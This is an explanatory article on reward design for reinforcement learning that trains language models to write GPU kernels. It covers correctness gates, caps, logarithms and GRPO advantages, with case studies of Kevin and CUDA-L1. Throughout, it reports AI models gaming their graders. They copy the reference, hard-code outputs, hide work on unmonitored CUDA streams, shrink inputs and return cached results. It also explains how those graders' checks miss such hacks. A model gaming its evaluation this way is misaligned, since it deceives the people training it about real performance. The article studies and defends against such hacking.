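# Correctness gates, caps and logarithms in speedup rewards for training models to write GPU kernels

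## How a kernel's running time becomes a training reward

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Neural networks are built from such computations, so faster kernels lower the cost of training and running them. Writing fast kernels takes experts a long time. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the Transformer network's central operation that appeared five years after the Transformer. After Nvidia released its Hopper GPUs, engineers needed two more years to adapt FlashAttention to them.

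Since 2025 several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models to write GPU kernels. The model writes many candidate kernels, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually combines a check that the kernel computes the right result with a measurement of how much faster it runs than an ordinary program. That measurement can be wrong by accident, and a model can also learn to write kernels that make it wrong. Most projects clip the speed part of the reward, take its logarithm, replace it with a few fixed levels, or reject values too large to believe.

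### The tasks

The common task set is KernelBench, which has 250 workloads written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Level 1 has 100 single operations. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can merge into one step to reduce memory reads and writes. Level 3 has 50 whole networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

Each task supplies a reference implementation, which is a short PyTorch program. The generated kernel must produce the same output in less time. The task also fixes the shape of the inputs and includes a function that fills them with random numbers. The language model returns a replacement program, and it can choose which operations to rewrite and how. A program called the harness compiles, tests and times the replacement, then returns its score.

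Ouyang and colleagues built KernelBench to evaluate models and didn't divide its tasks into training and test sets, so projects that train on it make their own split. When they published it, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average in a single attempt. By July 2026, correctness was largely no longer the obstacle. In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a correct kernel within five attempts for at least 96% of the tasks at every level. But with PyTorch's fast matrix mode for modern GPUs switched on, the average speedup was 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. Large, genuine speedups over a good reference are still uncommon.

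### From source code to speedup ratio

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical path for one sample. The harness first checks the answer's format and looks for known tricks. It then compiles the kernel, runs it and compares its output with the reference's. It times only kernels that pass all these checks.

KernelBench tests a kernel's correctness on five random inputs. On each, the output must match the reference within an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. The test has to sample inputs because no procedure can decide, for programs in general, whether two of them always give the same result. To check whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on five inputs and on a hundred. Fifty kernels passed every time, and none passed on some inputs and failed on others.

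That result is less reassuring than it looks, because all hundred inputs came from the same distribution. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) planted thousands of small faults in working kernels and kept the 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. The official check missed 16.9% of them. One example is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into fractions that sum to one. With 393,216 elements, the average fraction is about 0.0000025, far below the tolerance, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every time, no matter how many random inputs are drawn from the same range.

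The KernelBench harness times both the reference program and the generated kernel. It runs each one three times to warm up the GPU, then averages the times of the next hundred runs. The speedup ratio is the reference's time divided by the kernel's, so if the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the kernel takes 1, the ratio is 2.

Ouyang and colleagues report that repeated timings varied by less than 3% on a GPU running nothing else. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses the median instead of the mean because timings did not reliably stay within 3% in the long coding-agent runs it describes. In *KREX*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran eight benchmarking jobs on one GPU without protection, and measured times rose to between 1.5 and 3.2 times their undisturbed values. If such a disturbance slows the reference's run but not the kernel's, the measured speedup ratio is too high.

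Keeping a GPU free for each measurement is wasteful because the timed loop takes only 0.22 seconds of a typical 2.6-second job, and start-up and compilation take most of the rest. The training harness in *KernelZero* (2026) therefore compiles kernels in parallel on CPUs and sends each compiled kernel to a GPU that runs one candidate at a time.

Very short tasks also distort the ratio, because the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can exceed the time spent on computation. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks finished in microseconds. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, enlarged them so that each should run for 1 to 15 milliseconds. The task for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

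### Gate, cap, logarithm and levels

The harness now has a verdict on correctness and a speedup ratio, and the project has to turn them into one number.

With a correctness gate, a kernel gets a speedup reward only if it passes the correctness tests, so one that runs ten times faster than the reference but returns wrong numbers gets nothing for its speed. Some projects add more conditions to the gate. In *MusaCoder* (2026), which covers kernels for GPUs made by the Chinese company Moore Threads, a kernel also fails if it uses PyTorch for parts of the work where that is forbidden.

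A cap is an upper limit on the speedup ratio, or on the reward computed from it. Under a cap of 3, a ratio of 50 counts as 3, while a ratio of 2 is unchanged.

Log-scaling sets the reward to the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the reward. With base-2 logarithms, a ratio of 2 gives a reward of 1, a ratio of 4 gives 2 and a ratio of 16 gives 4. The reward has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, and a ratio of 1,024 gives 10. Several projects combine the logarithm with a cap.

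Fixed reward levels depend only on the range the speedup falls into. For example, if a correct kernel earns 1 and a correct kernel that beats the reference earns 2, speedups of 1.2x and 50x both earn 2. *CUDA Agent* (2026) is the main example of this approach.

A harness can also reject implausible measurements, as *MusaCoder* does by treating anomalous speedups as failures. One way to identify such speedups is to compare the reported time with the shortest time the hardware physically allows. The Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that an Nvidia H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4096-by-4096 matrices in a common 16-bit format, so a shorter reported time indicates an error.

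### From reward to weight update

Most of these projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same task, 16 of them in *Kevin*'s single-turn training, and the method scores each answer against the others. The result is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The advantage multiplies the gradient that would make the answer more probable, so a positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger absolute value makes the update stronger.

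Two variants do not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), only subtracts the group mean. The leave-one-out method subtracts the mean of the other answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two differ only by a constant factor, G/(G − 1) for a group of G answers. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out because including an answer in its own baseline partly cancels that answer's signal.

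Suppose four kernels form a group, and each kernel's reward is its speedup ratio behind a correctness gate. One kernel returns wrong output and earns 0. The other three are correct and earn 1, 2 and 5. The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.87. *OR Else* (2026) points out that implementations differ in how they compute the deviation and add a small constant to it. The figures here divide by the full group size and omit the constant.

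| Kernel | Reward | GRPO | Mean only | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 0 | −1.07 | −2.00 | −2.67 |
| As fast as the reference | 1 | −0.53 | −1.00 | −1.33 |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five times as fast | 5 | +1.60 | +3.00 | +4.00 |

A reward's effect on the model depends on the other rewards in the group. The kernel that runs twice as fast as the reference becomes neither more nor less likely, because its reward of 2 equals the group's average. A correct kernel that only matches the reference's speed becomes less likely, because its reward is below that average.

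If the harness reports 50 instead of 5 for the last kernel, that kernel's advantage rises from 3 to 36.75 under the mean-only formula. Under standard GRPO it rises only from 1.60 to 1.73, because the large value also inflates the standard deviation. In a group of four, a standard GRPO advantage cannot exceed the square root of 3, about 1.73, however large the reward. The legitimate kernel with a ratio of 2 is still affected: its GRPO advantage drops from 0 to −0.53, so training now discourages it.

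Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with a group of eight answers. If seven earn 0 and one earns 1, the lone success has a GRPO advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an even split. Subtracting the mean without dividing gives 0.88 and 0.5. The model almost never solves hard kernel tasks, and the lone answer that earns a positive reward on one may have done so by cheating.

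*CUDA Agent* trains with PPO, an older method, instead of group scoring. In PPO, a second network estimates the expected reward, and that estimate serves as the baseline.

### Timing outliers and exploits

A very large speedup ratio can be genuine. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, and the reference builds the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros. Several models wrote kernels that scale each row of the other matrix instead, which gives the same product. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* post reports a speedup of more than 12x for this approach.

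False large ratios have two sources, and *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports both. The first is measurement noise. Even with a GPU reserved for each test and many repeated runs, Li, Sun and colleagues occasionally saw "spurious large speedups due to GPU turbulence". These outliers are unrelated to the kernel's code, so they can affect any kernel, and a second measurement will usually not repeat them.

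The second source is the kernel itself. In an early version of the same project, 82 of 250 generated kernels exploited a flaw in how the harness timed them, and the project recorded a false overall speedup of 18. Zhang and colleagues found a kernel that exploited the correctness test. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged when the input had the same shape as the test input. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the output was correct, and the harness reported a speedup of 374.

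Timing an exploit again on the same harness gives the same false result. More importantly for training, the exploit is in code that the model wrote, so an update that rewards it makes the model more likely to write it again. A timing outlier can spoil one update, but it does not favour any particular way of writing kernels.

Projects justify their caps and logarithms mostly by pointing to outliers. Liu and colleagues clip the ratio because of "rare timing artifacts". *AMDKernelVault* (2026) cites noisy timings and the side effects of compiling and tuning a kernel while it runs. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) cites the risk that extreme values will dominate the signal. Li and colleagues, by contrast, say they clip rewards to defend against cheating.

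The reasoning is sound for outliers, because an occasional anomalous reading of 50 that counts as 3 does little damage. It does not extend to exploits without further argument. A kernel with a measured speedup of 374 under a cap of 3 receives a reward of 3 every time the model writes it, while most legitimate kernels in its group receive less. Evaluating a reward design therefore requires working out both the reward and the advantage an exploit receives after passing the gate, because a transform can cut the reward by a factor of a hundred and still leave the exploit with the highest reward in its group.

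## Kevin: an uncapped speedup behind a correctness check

Kevin is a language model that Baronio and colleagues, at Stanford and Cognition AI, trained to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs. If a kernel passes the correctness check, its full speedup ratio counts toward the reward, with no cap or logarithm. Training started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and used 180 KernelBench tasks, half from Level 1 and half from Level 2.

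### The score

Each kernel gets a score S:

S = 0.3 · correct + (T_reference / T_kernel) · correct

Here "correct" is 1 if the kernel passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A correct kernel that matches the reference's speed scores 1.3, one that runs twice as fast scores 2.3, and one with a false speedup ratio of 100 scores 100.3.

Baronio and colleagues chose the bonus of 0.3 by experiment. With a bonus of 1, the training reward levelled off and then fell, because the model focused on correctness and did too little to find faster kernels. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. These were small runs with one attempt per task, and one-attempt training with the final score levelled off too, after about 50 steps. The runs therefore suggest that a small bonus is better, but they provide little evidence for 0.3 in particular.

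A larger bonus leaves less incentive to make a correct kernel faster, because it changes how kernels compare within a group. For example, a group might contain one wrong kernel and two correct ones, one as fast as the reference and the other twice as fast. Under standard GRPO, the advantage of the fastest kernel exceeds that of the kernel matching the reference by 1.22 with no bonus, by 1.06 with a bonus of 0.3 and by 0.80 with a bonus of 1.

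Baronio and colleagues also tried rewarding partial progress, such as code that compiled or ran. They dropped these rewards because the model over-optimized for those steps and produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. The drawback is that nearly every answer to a task beyond the model's ability now scores exactly 0, so any answer that scores above 0 beats almost all the others.

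In *StitchCUDA*, a later project on whole GPU programs, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to the score for another reason. It gives 0.301 to a correct kernel that runs a thousand times slower than the reference, and nothing to a well-optimized kernel with one small error. They argue that this pushes a model towards writing kernels that change only a trivial part of the program.

### Credit across turns

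With one attempt per task, many kernels that needed only a small fix scored 0. Baronio and colleagues therefore gave the model four successive attempts. After each one, it received an error message, a notice that the output was wrong, or the speedup it had achieved, which it could use in writing the next kernel. They sampled 16 of these four-turn trajectories for each task and treated every turn as a separate training sample.

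A turn's reward is its own score plus a discounted share of the later scores in the same trajectory:

R_t = S_t + 0.4 · S_(t+1) + 0.16 · S_(t+2) + 0.064 · S_(t+3)

Each turn's reward includes the discounted scores of later turns because a failed first attempt can lead to a fast third one. If each turn earned only its own score, training would discourage that first attempt. Giving every turn the best score in the trajectory would ignore what each turn contributed. Baronio and colleagues compared summing the discounted scores with taking the largest one, using discounts of 0.4 and 0.8 for each. The model trained with the sum and a discount of 0.4 improved most over eight turns.

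One of the Kevin paper's worked examples is a 3D convolution followed by three operations that take little compute. The table shows how its first four turns score as a training trajectory, and how they would score if the harness wrongly measured the fourth kernel's speedup as 100x.

| Turn | Measured speedup | Score | Reward | Reward if turn 4 falsely measures 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06x | 1.36 | 1.60 | 7.92 |
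| 2 | Did not compile | 0 | 0.60 | 16.41 |
| 3 | 0.61x | 0.91 | 1.51 | 41.03 |
| 4 | 1.19x | 1.49 | 1.49 | 100.30 |

The false score adds about 40 to the reward of turn 3, 16 to turn 2 and 6 to turn 1. The reward for the kernel that did not compile is now ten times that of any turn in the honest trajectory. A timing outlier in turn 4 would spread backwards in the same way and distort four training samples. With a discount of 0.8, the false score would have added about 80, 64 and 51 to turns 3, 2 and 1.

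A false ratio of this size is realistic. Wafer, a company whose agent writes GPU kernels, reports in its *Case Study* (2026) that a false speedup of 104.89x on a KernelBench task got past its checks.

The reward for an exploit is even larger when the model finds it early. If a kernel with a false 100x speedup appears in turn 1 and the model repeats it three times, the first turn's reward is 163, because it includes credit for the repeats. The model is likely to repeat the kernel because the harness reports the false speedup to it as a success to build on.

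### Copied references

Baronio and colleagues describe cheating that gains far less than a false 100x speedup. They began with smaller models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which often returned the PyTorch reference instead of writing a working kernel. Sometimes the models copied the reference, and sometimes they kept it as a fallback behind a CUDA kernel that did not work. A copy passes the correctness test and is accurately timed at the reference's speed, so it scores 1.3.

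QwQ-32B found a partial version of the same shortcut. On Level 2 tasks it merged only the operations that need little compute, such as ReLU, and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. Li, Zhang and colleagues print a kernel of this kind from the finished Kevin model. Its reported speedup of 1.05x would score 1.35 in training. The genuine attempt in turn 3 of the table, which rewrote the convolution and ran at 0.61x, scored 0.91.

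In response, Baronio and colleagues moved from the 7B model to QwQ-32B, which could write enough correct kernels to earn rewards legitimately. They also tightened the gate so that any answer containing PyTorch's neural-network operators or the Python keywords that the fallback tricks need scores 0. Separately, they fixed a fault in the harness that let a kernel pass after computing only part of its output. None of these changes altered the speedup term.

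The fixes did not fully stop Kevin from copying PyTorch code or hard-coding outputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues placed Kevin in their own system, which gave it 15 rounds per task, and had CUDA experts look for both behaviors, which the prompt forbade. Kevin still produced at least one such answer on 22 of 50 tasks, and on 4 tasks it produced nothing else. Qwen3-32B, a general model without kernel training, did so on 10 tasks, but never in all 15 rounds. Kevin was not trained from Qwen3-32B, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Kevin's training. It is also unclear whether such answers passed the check during training or Kevin returned to them once the check was gone.

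Li, Zhang and colleagues blame the check itself, because a strict rule gives 0 to legitimate kernels that keep one PyTorch operation in a long program, while a loose rule accepts copies. Starting from a stronger model does not fully solve the problem either. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, the first of which is a program that calls the reference operator. The Scaling Intelligence Lab also lists calls to existing operators among the common tricks on KernelBench, and warns that new exploits appear after each patch.

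### One rewarded kernel among failures

Baronio and colleagues also explain why the weak model learned to copy. When a model cannot produce correct kernels, the hacked ones are probably the only ones with a positive reward, and they "get disproportionately reinforced due to advantage normalization", as the GRPO formula implies.

Suppose one answer in a group of G earns a reward r and the others earn 0. The mean is r/G. The rewarded answer lies r(G − 1)/G above the mean, and each of the other G − 1 answers lies r/G below it. Averaging the squared distances gives a variance of r²(G − 1)/G², so:

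std = r · √(G − 1) / G

A = [r(G − 1)/G] / [r · √(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1)

The reward r cancels, so in a group of 16, the only rewarded answer has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, and each failure has −0.26. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, also shows that the advantage doesn't depend on the size of the reward. It divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which gives 3.75 for a group of 16. *ViRA* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged.

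The next table applies this to a group of 16 in which 15 kernels fail. All rewards include Kevin's bonus of 0.3, and the capped and logarithmic versions are hypothetical.

| The one rewarded kernel | Reward | GRPO advantage | Mean-only advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference, 1x | 1.3 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Honest kernel, 2x | 2.3 | 3.87 | 2.16 |
| False 100x, uncapped | 100.3 | 3.87 | 94.03 |
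| False 100x, ratio capped at 3 | 3.3 | 3.87 | 3.09 |
| False 100x, base-2 logarithm | 6.9 | 3.87 | 6.51 |

If training only subtracts the mean reward, the cap cuts the false kernel's advantage by a factor of thirty. If training also divides by the standard deviation, neither the cap nor the logarithm has any effect, and a plain copy of the reference is reinforced as strongly as a kernel with a false 100x speedup.

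A transform can matter here only if it lowers the lone reward to the level of a failure. A logarithm without a correctness bonus does that when the measured ratio is exactly 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, but measured ratios are rarely exact. Li, Zhang and colleagues show a Kevin answer that copies the reference and has a measured speedup of 1.004x. The base-2 logarithm of that speedup is 0.006. If this were the only positive reward among 16, its advantage would again be 3.87, ignoring the small constant that some implementations add to the standard deviation.

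This disproportion is the difficulty bias described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the general formula for pass-or-fail rewards, in which a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of the group that succeeds. The lone copy among 16 therefore gets almost four times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for lucky guesses on mathematics problems.

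Normalization causes only part of this. If training subtracts the mean but skips the division, the ratio is still 1.9, and when only one answer in a group earns a reward, training still encourages only that answer. A later section covers experiments that remove the division.

Other safeguards in the training method do little about this. GRPO clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer, but Wang and colleagues point out that this does not limit the advantage. Kevin's training also limits the size of each update, which shortens the step without changing which answers dominate it. Baronio and colleagues set the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero because it slowed learning.

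Li, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless credit a cap with reducing hacking. They add 0.3 to the speedup ratio as Kevin does, adjust the result by a language model's rating of the code, and limit the reward to 5. In their view, the cap leaves undetected hacked kernels with little influence on training. But they train with groups of eight and divide by the standard deviation, so a lone hacked kernel gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, with or without the cap. A copy of the reference earns at most 1.95, so the cap doesn't affect it. They also did not test the cap separately. When they trained with only correctness and speedup, the number of tasks with hacking rose from 8 to 16 out of 50, but that run also lacked the language model's rating and its penalty for detected hacks.

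In Kevin's multi-turn training the group is larger, because Baronio and colleagues normalize over all 64 samples for a task. Suppose the only success among them is a hacked kernel in the fourth turn of one trajectory. That kernel gets an advantage of 7.28, the failed third, second and first turns before it get 2.80, 1.00 and 0.29, and each of the other 60 samples gets −0.19. These advantages are the same whether the hack is a copy that scores 1.3 or a false 100x speedup that scores 100.3. A cap would therefore reduce the raw reward that flows back to the earlier turns, but not their credit in the update.

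A weak model can produce such groups often. If it copies the reference in 2% of its answers and fails in the rest, almost a quarter of its groups of 16 contain exactly one copy. Training on each of these groups makes copying more common. A stronger starting model helps because genuine kernels then earn rewards in the same groups, although an exploit with a higher score can still be reinforced most.

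Difficulty may also make models more inclined to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with deliberate loopholes, at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose with each level. The study evaluated the models without training them, so it supports the link between difficulty and cheating but doesn't test the effect of normalization.

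### Results

Baronio and colleagues evaluated Kevin on 100 tasks unseen in training: 20 from KernelBench and 80 new ones built in the style of Level 2. Each model generated 128 kernels per task, in 16 trajectories of eight turns. A task counted as solved if any of its kernels was correct, and its speedup was that of the fastest correct kernel, or 0 if there was none.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup | Tasks at 1x or better |
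|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53x | 23% |
| One-attempt training | 82% | 0.85x | 43% |
| Kevin, four-turn training | 82% | 1.10x | 43% |

Part of the rise in mean speedup comes from solving more tasks, since failures count as 0. On solved tasks alone, the mean rose from about 0.95x to 1.34x. The results also depend on many attempts. A single eight-turn trajectory solved a task 46% of the time, with a mean speedup of 0.40x. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed hacked answers by hand and found a similar success rate for Kevin, which solved 19 of 40 Level 1 and 2 tasks.

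The mean has no cap either, so one false 100x speedup among the 100 tasks would have added 1.0 to it. The reported figures rule out a speedup that large. Kevin's best speedups sum to about 110, and 43 tasks reached at least 1x, 20 of them at least 1.5x, so no single speedup can exceed about 60x. Large false speedups evidently did not drive Kevin's scores at the end of training.

Baronio and colleagues report no variant with a capped or logarithmic speedup, and they don't report how often hacking occurred before and after their fixes, so their results cannot show what a cap would have changed. The hacks they describe score about 1.3, and a cap of 3 or 5 would not have lowered those scores.

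## CUDA-L1: clipping rewards and re-measuring suspicious speedups

CUDA-L1 is a model that Li and colleagues, of the DeepReinforce team, trained to make CUDA code faster. Its reward for a correct kernel is the measured speedup ratio, as in Kevin, but Li and colleagues add several safeguards that Kevin's developers did not. They time each kernel for half an hour and repeat surprisingly good measurements on a second GPU to reduce measurement noise. They also clip the rewards and have another language model inspect suspicious code to guard against cheating.

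Li and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 2,105 working kernels written by six language models, including DeepSeek-V3, then on its own successful kernels. Only the third stage, which uses GRPO, rewards speed. The correctness gate requires a kernel to match the reference on 1,000 random inputs, because Li and colleagues found the five used by KernelBench insufficient. Testing more inputs of the same kind still doesn't catch a fault that typical inputs never expose.

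### Half an hour per kernel

Each round of timing runs both the reference and the generated kernel on a GPU reserved for that test, then divides the reference's time by the kernel's. The harness picks the order at random because the program that runs second benefits from caches warmed up by the first. Since every round includes both programs, anything that slows the GPU for several minutes slows both. The rounds continue for 30 minutes and produce between tens of thousands and a million ratios. At that rate, a group of 16 kernels would take eight GPU-hours to measure.

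The harness then divides the ratios into seven buckets and averages each one. If the variance of the seven averages exceeds 0.005, it discards the measurement. Otherwise the reward is the median of the seven averages. Suppose six buckets each average 1.2 and a disturbance raises the seventh. The seventh average can reach about 1.4 before the harness discards the measurement. At 1.4, the median is still 1.2, while the mean would be 1.23.

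Because the variance limit is a fixed number, it is much stricter for large ratios. A variance of 0.005 is a standard deviation of 0.07, which is 7% of a ratio of 1 but 0.14% of a ratio of 50. Intermittent noise would rarely produce a false 50x steady enough to meet the limit. A kernel that is fast in every round, or only appears to be, is more likely to pass, because each average covers thousands of rounds.

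Finally, the harness rounds the ratio towards 1, to two decimals, so 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00. A copy of the reference that measures 1.004x, like the Kevin answer described earlier, earns exactly 1. This stops training from favouring one copy over another because of noise, but a copy still earns more than a kernel that fails, which earns 0.

### A second GPU for large speedups

Some large false speedups still got through, so Li and colleagues added another check. If a kernel's speedup is above 3x, or more than twice the previous best, the harness measures it again on another GPU of the same type and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

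Re-measuring works well against timing outliers. If a disturbance makes a kernel with a true speedup of 1.3x measure 6x, the measurement on the second GPU will most likely be about 1.3x, and the harness will reject the result. It would accept the 6x only if a second disturbance produced a ratio between 5.4 and 6.6. Smaller outliers can fail to trigger the check. If the best earlier kernel reached 1.6x, a false reading of 2.5x is below both thresholds and counts in full, though it does far less damage than a false 50x.

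Re-measuring a suspicious speedup on a second GPU rejects outliers because they don't repeat, but it doesn't catch exploits. The second GPU runs the same code under the same harness, so a flaw that turns a real 1x into 50x on the first GPU will do the same on the second. An exploit's measurement repeats just as reliably as that of a genuinely fast kernel, such as the 64x one that CUDA-L1 found for multiplying by a diagonal matrix. If the two measurements agree, the rule accepts the false ratio at its full size.

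### The timing exploit

Li and colleagues found such an exploit early in training. A GPU can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at once. KernelBench's timer measured only the main stream, and CUDA-L1 learned to write kernels that put work on additional streams, so the timer missed part of the running time. Of 250 early kernels, 82 exploited this flaw, producing the false overall speedup of 18x mentioned earlier.

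If the other 168 kernels averaged a 3.12x speedup, which is CUDA-L1's final mean over all tasks, the false speedups from the 82 exploits must have averaged about 48x to bring the overall mean to 18x.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, had encountered this weakness five months before CUDA-L1 appeared. It excluded 17 solutions that used streams from *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) because it could not time them properly. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's list of known hacks on KernelBench also includes timing one stream while the work runs on another.

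Li and colleagues concluded that instructions in the prompt could not solve the problem, and changed the timer to wait for all of a kernel's streams to finish before recording the end time. A kernel that moves its work to another stream is then timed in full and rewarded only for its actual speedup. This fix does not require an estimate of the largest believable speedup, and it does not lower the reward for a genuinely fast kernel.

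Accurate timing doesn't prevent two other hacks that CUDA-L1 learned. One was to shrink task parameters such as the batch size, so that its kernels had less to compute. The other was to store results and return them when a new input occupied the same memory address as an old one. The correctness test should catch a stale result, but in a few cases the old output was within the tolerance. Li and colleagues don't say how often either hack occurred.

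### Clipping standardized rewards

The clip is the part of CUDA-L1 that comes closest to a cap. Li and colleagues call it reward smoothing, and its purpose is to keep the model from giving too much weight to any single high-reward solution, "whether legitimate or not". It has two steps:

r_normalized = (r − μ) / σ

r_smooth = clip(r_normalized, −k, k), with k = 1.5

Here r is the kernel's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of "the reward distribution". The clip replaces any value above 1.5 with 1.5 and any value below −1.5 with −1.5.

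Li and colleagues chose 1.5 because they regard a 1.5x speedup over PyTorch as already significant, but the clip applies to standardized rewards, so it takes effect 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The corresponding speedup, μ + 1.5σ, depends on the other rewards. It is 1.8x when the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, and 18x when they are 3 and 10.

Clipping at the lower limit can also weaken the incentive that the correctness gate provides. In the first of these cases, that limit is 0.6x, so a correct kernel that runs at 0.6x gets the same value as one that fails.

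The paper doesn't specify which samples μ and σ describe. In a blog post about the project, Li and colleagues call them "rolling statistics updated every 100 iterations", which suggests they cover many more samples than one group. The post also describes k as the maximum reasonable speedup, repeating the confusion of units.

The choice of pool matters because GRPO normalizes the smoothed rewards again, this time within each group. Li and colleagues don't report the resulting advantages, so what follows is an inference from their formulas.

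Suppose first that μ and σ come from the group itself, and that one exploit is the only success among 16 kernels. Its standardized reward is 3.87, and each failure's is −0.26. Clipping lowers the 3.87 to 1.5, but GRPO then normalizes the rewards again. As the Kevin example showed, when the other 15 rewards are equal, a single higher one gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whatever its size. Clipping therefore doesn't reduce the exploit's advantage. Computing μ and σ from a wider pool would not help here, because the 15 failures would still have equal rewards below the exploit's.

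They do help in a group with several genuine successes. The next table shows eight kernels: two failures, two as fast as the reference, three slightly faster, and an exploit with a false speedup ratio of 50. The last column assumes a pool with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Kernel | GRPO advantage, no clip | Clip with group statistics | Clip with wider pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (two) | −0.43 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
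| 1.0x (two) | −0.37 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| 1.1x | −0.36 | −0.35 | +0.03 |
| 1.2x | −0.35 | −0.34 | +0.30 |
| 1.4x | −0.34 | −0.32 | +0.84 |
| False 50x | +2.64 | +2.64 | +1.91 |

With group statistics, the clip changes almost nothing. The exploit inflates the standard deviation before the clip is applied, so the legitimate kernels get similar normalized rewards, and training discourages the best of them nearly as much as it discourages a failed kernel. With statistics from the wider pool, the clip effectively caps speedups at 1.8x. The 1.4x kernel has a clearly positive advantage, so the model learns something about real speed from this group. The exploit still has the largest advantage, and training still makes it more likely.

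The wider pool protects training only while exploits are uncommon in it. If every exploit in the pool has the same false speedup and every other kernel has the same genuine one, an exploit's standardized reward is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of exploits. The same formula gives the advantage of a success under pass-or-fail rewards. The reward exceeds the clipping limit of 1.5 only if p is below 31%. The timing exploit appeared in 33% of the early kernels, and with that share in the pool, the standardized reward is 1.43 and the clip has no effect. Real rewards vary more than in this example, so the largest false speedups would still reach the limit, but the limit would correspond to a speedup of around 50x.

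Li and colleagues never tested smoothing separately. Their comparisons cover the training stages and the ways of choosing earlier kernels for the prompt, and none removes the clip. They also don't report how often the model cheated with and without clipping. The blog post mentions additional "dampening" for high rewards that look suspicious, but gives no formula for it.

### A model that looks for hacks

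When a reward rises sharply, Li and colleagues have DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read the code and judge whether it cheats. They keep a database of known hacks and add each new one they discover. For each kernel being checked, the system adds the three most similar cases to DeepSeek-R1's prompt. According to the blog post, the database holds more than 500 patterns and improves detection accuracy by 25%. The post also describes other checks, including of memory use and GPU activity, for speedups that seem too high, such as 10x for a simple operation.

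This kind of inspection can catch an exploit whose false speedup would reappear in a second measurement, because it examines how the kernel got its time. Li and colleagues report that the checker identifies reward hacking over 60% of the time, so it could miss up to two in five hacks. They don't report how often it wrongly flags a legitimate kernel.

A checker this imperfect could still make a cap more useful. Suppose it has a 60% chance of catching each hack, and a caught hack gets a reward of 0. Without a cap, an exploit with a false 50x speedup would get 20 on average, far more than a legitimate kernel at 1.42x, CUDA-L1's median speedup. With a cap of 3 but no checker, the exploit would get 3, still more than the legitimate kernel. With both, it would get 1.2 on average, less than the legitimate kernel.

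The calculation assumes that detection is a matter of chance each time, which may not be true. The checker could catch 60% of all hacks by nearly always recognising some kinds and nearly always missing others. Hacks of the kinds it misses would then earn 3 nearly every time, and training would favour them over the kinds it recognises. The trigger can also miss repeated hacks, because once the system has accepted one kernel with a false 50x speedup, the next kernel that uses the same trick is no longer a sharp rise over earlier rewards.

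### Scores that choose the next prompt

In CUDA-L1 a false score can also spread without any change to the model's weights, because each prompt includes two earlier kernels with their scores. Li and colleagues include the scores because, they argue, ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reward only to update the model, which never sees it while writing code. The model has to explain why one kernel is faster than the other, describe a better design and then write it. They call the method contrastive reinforcement learning.

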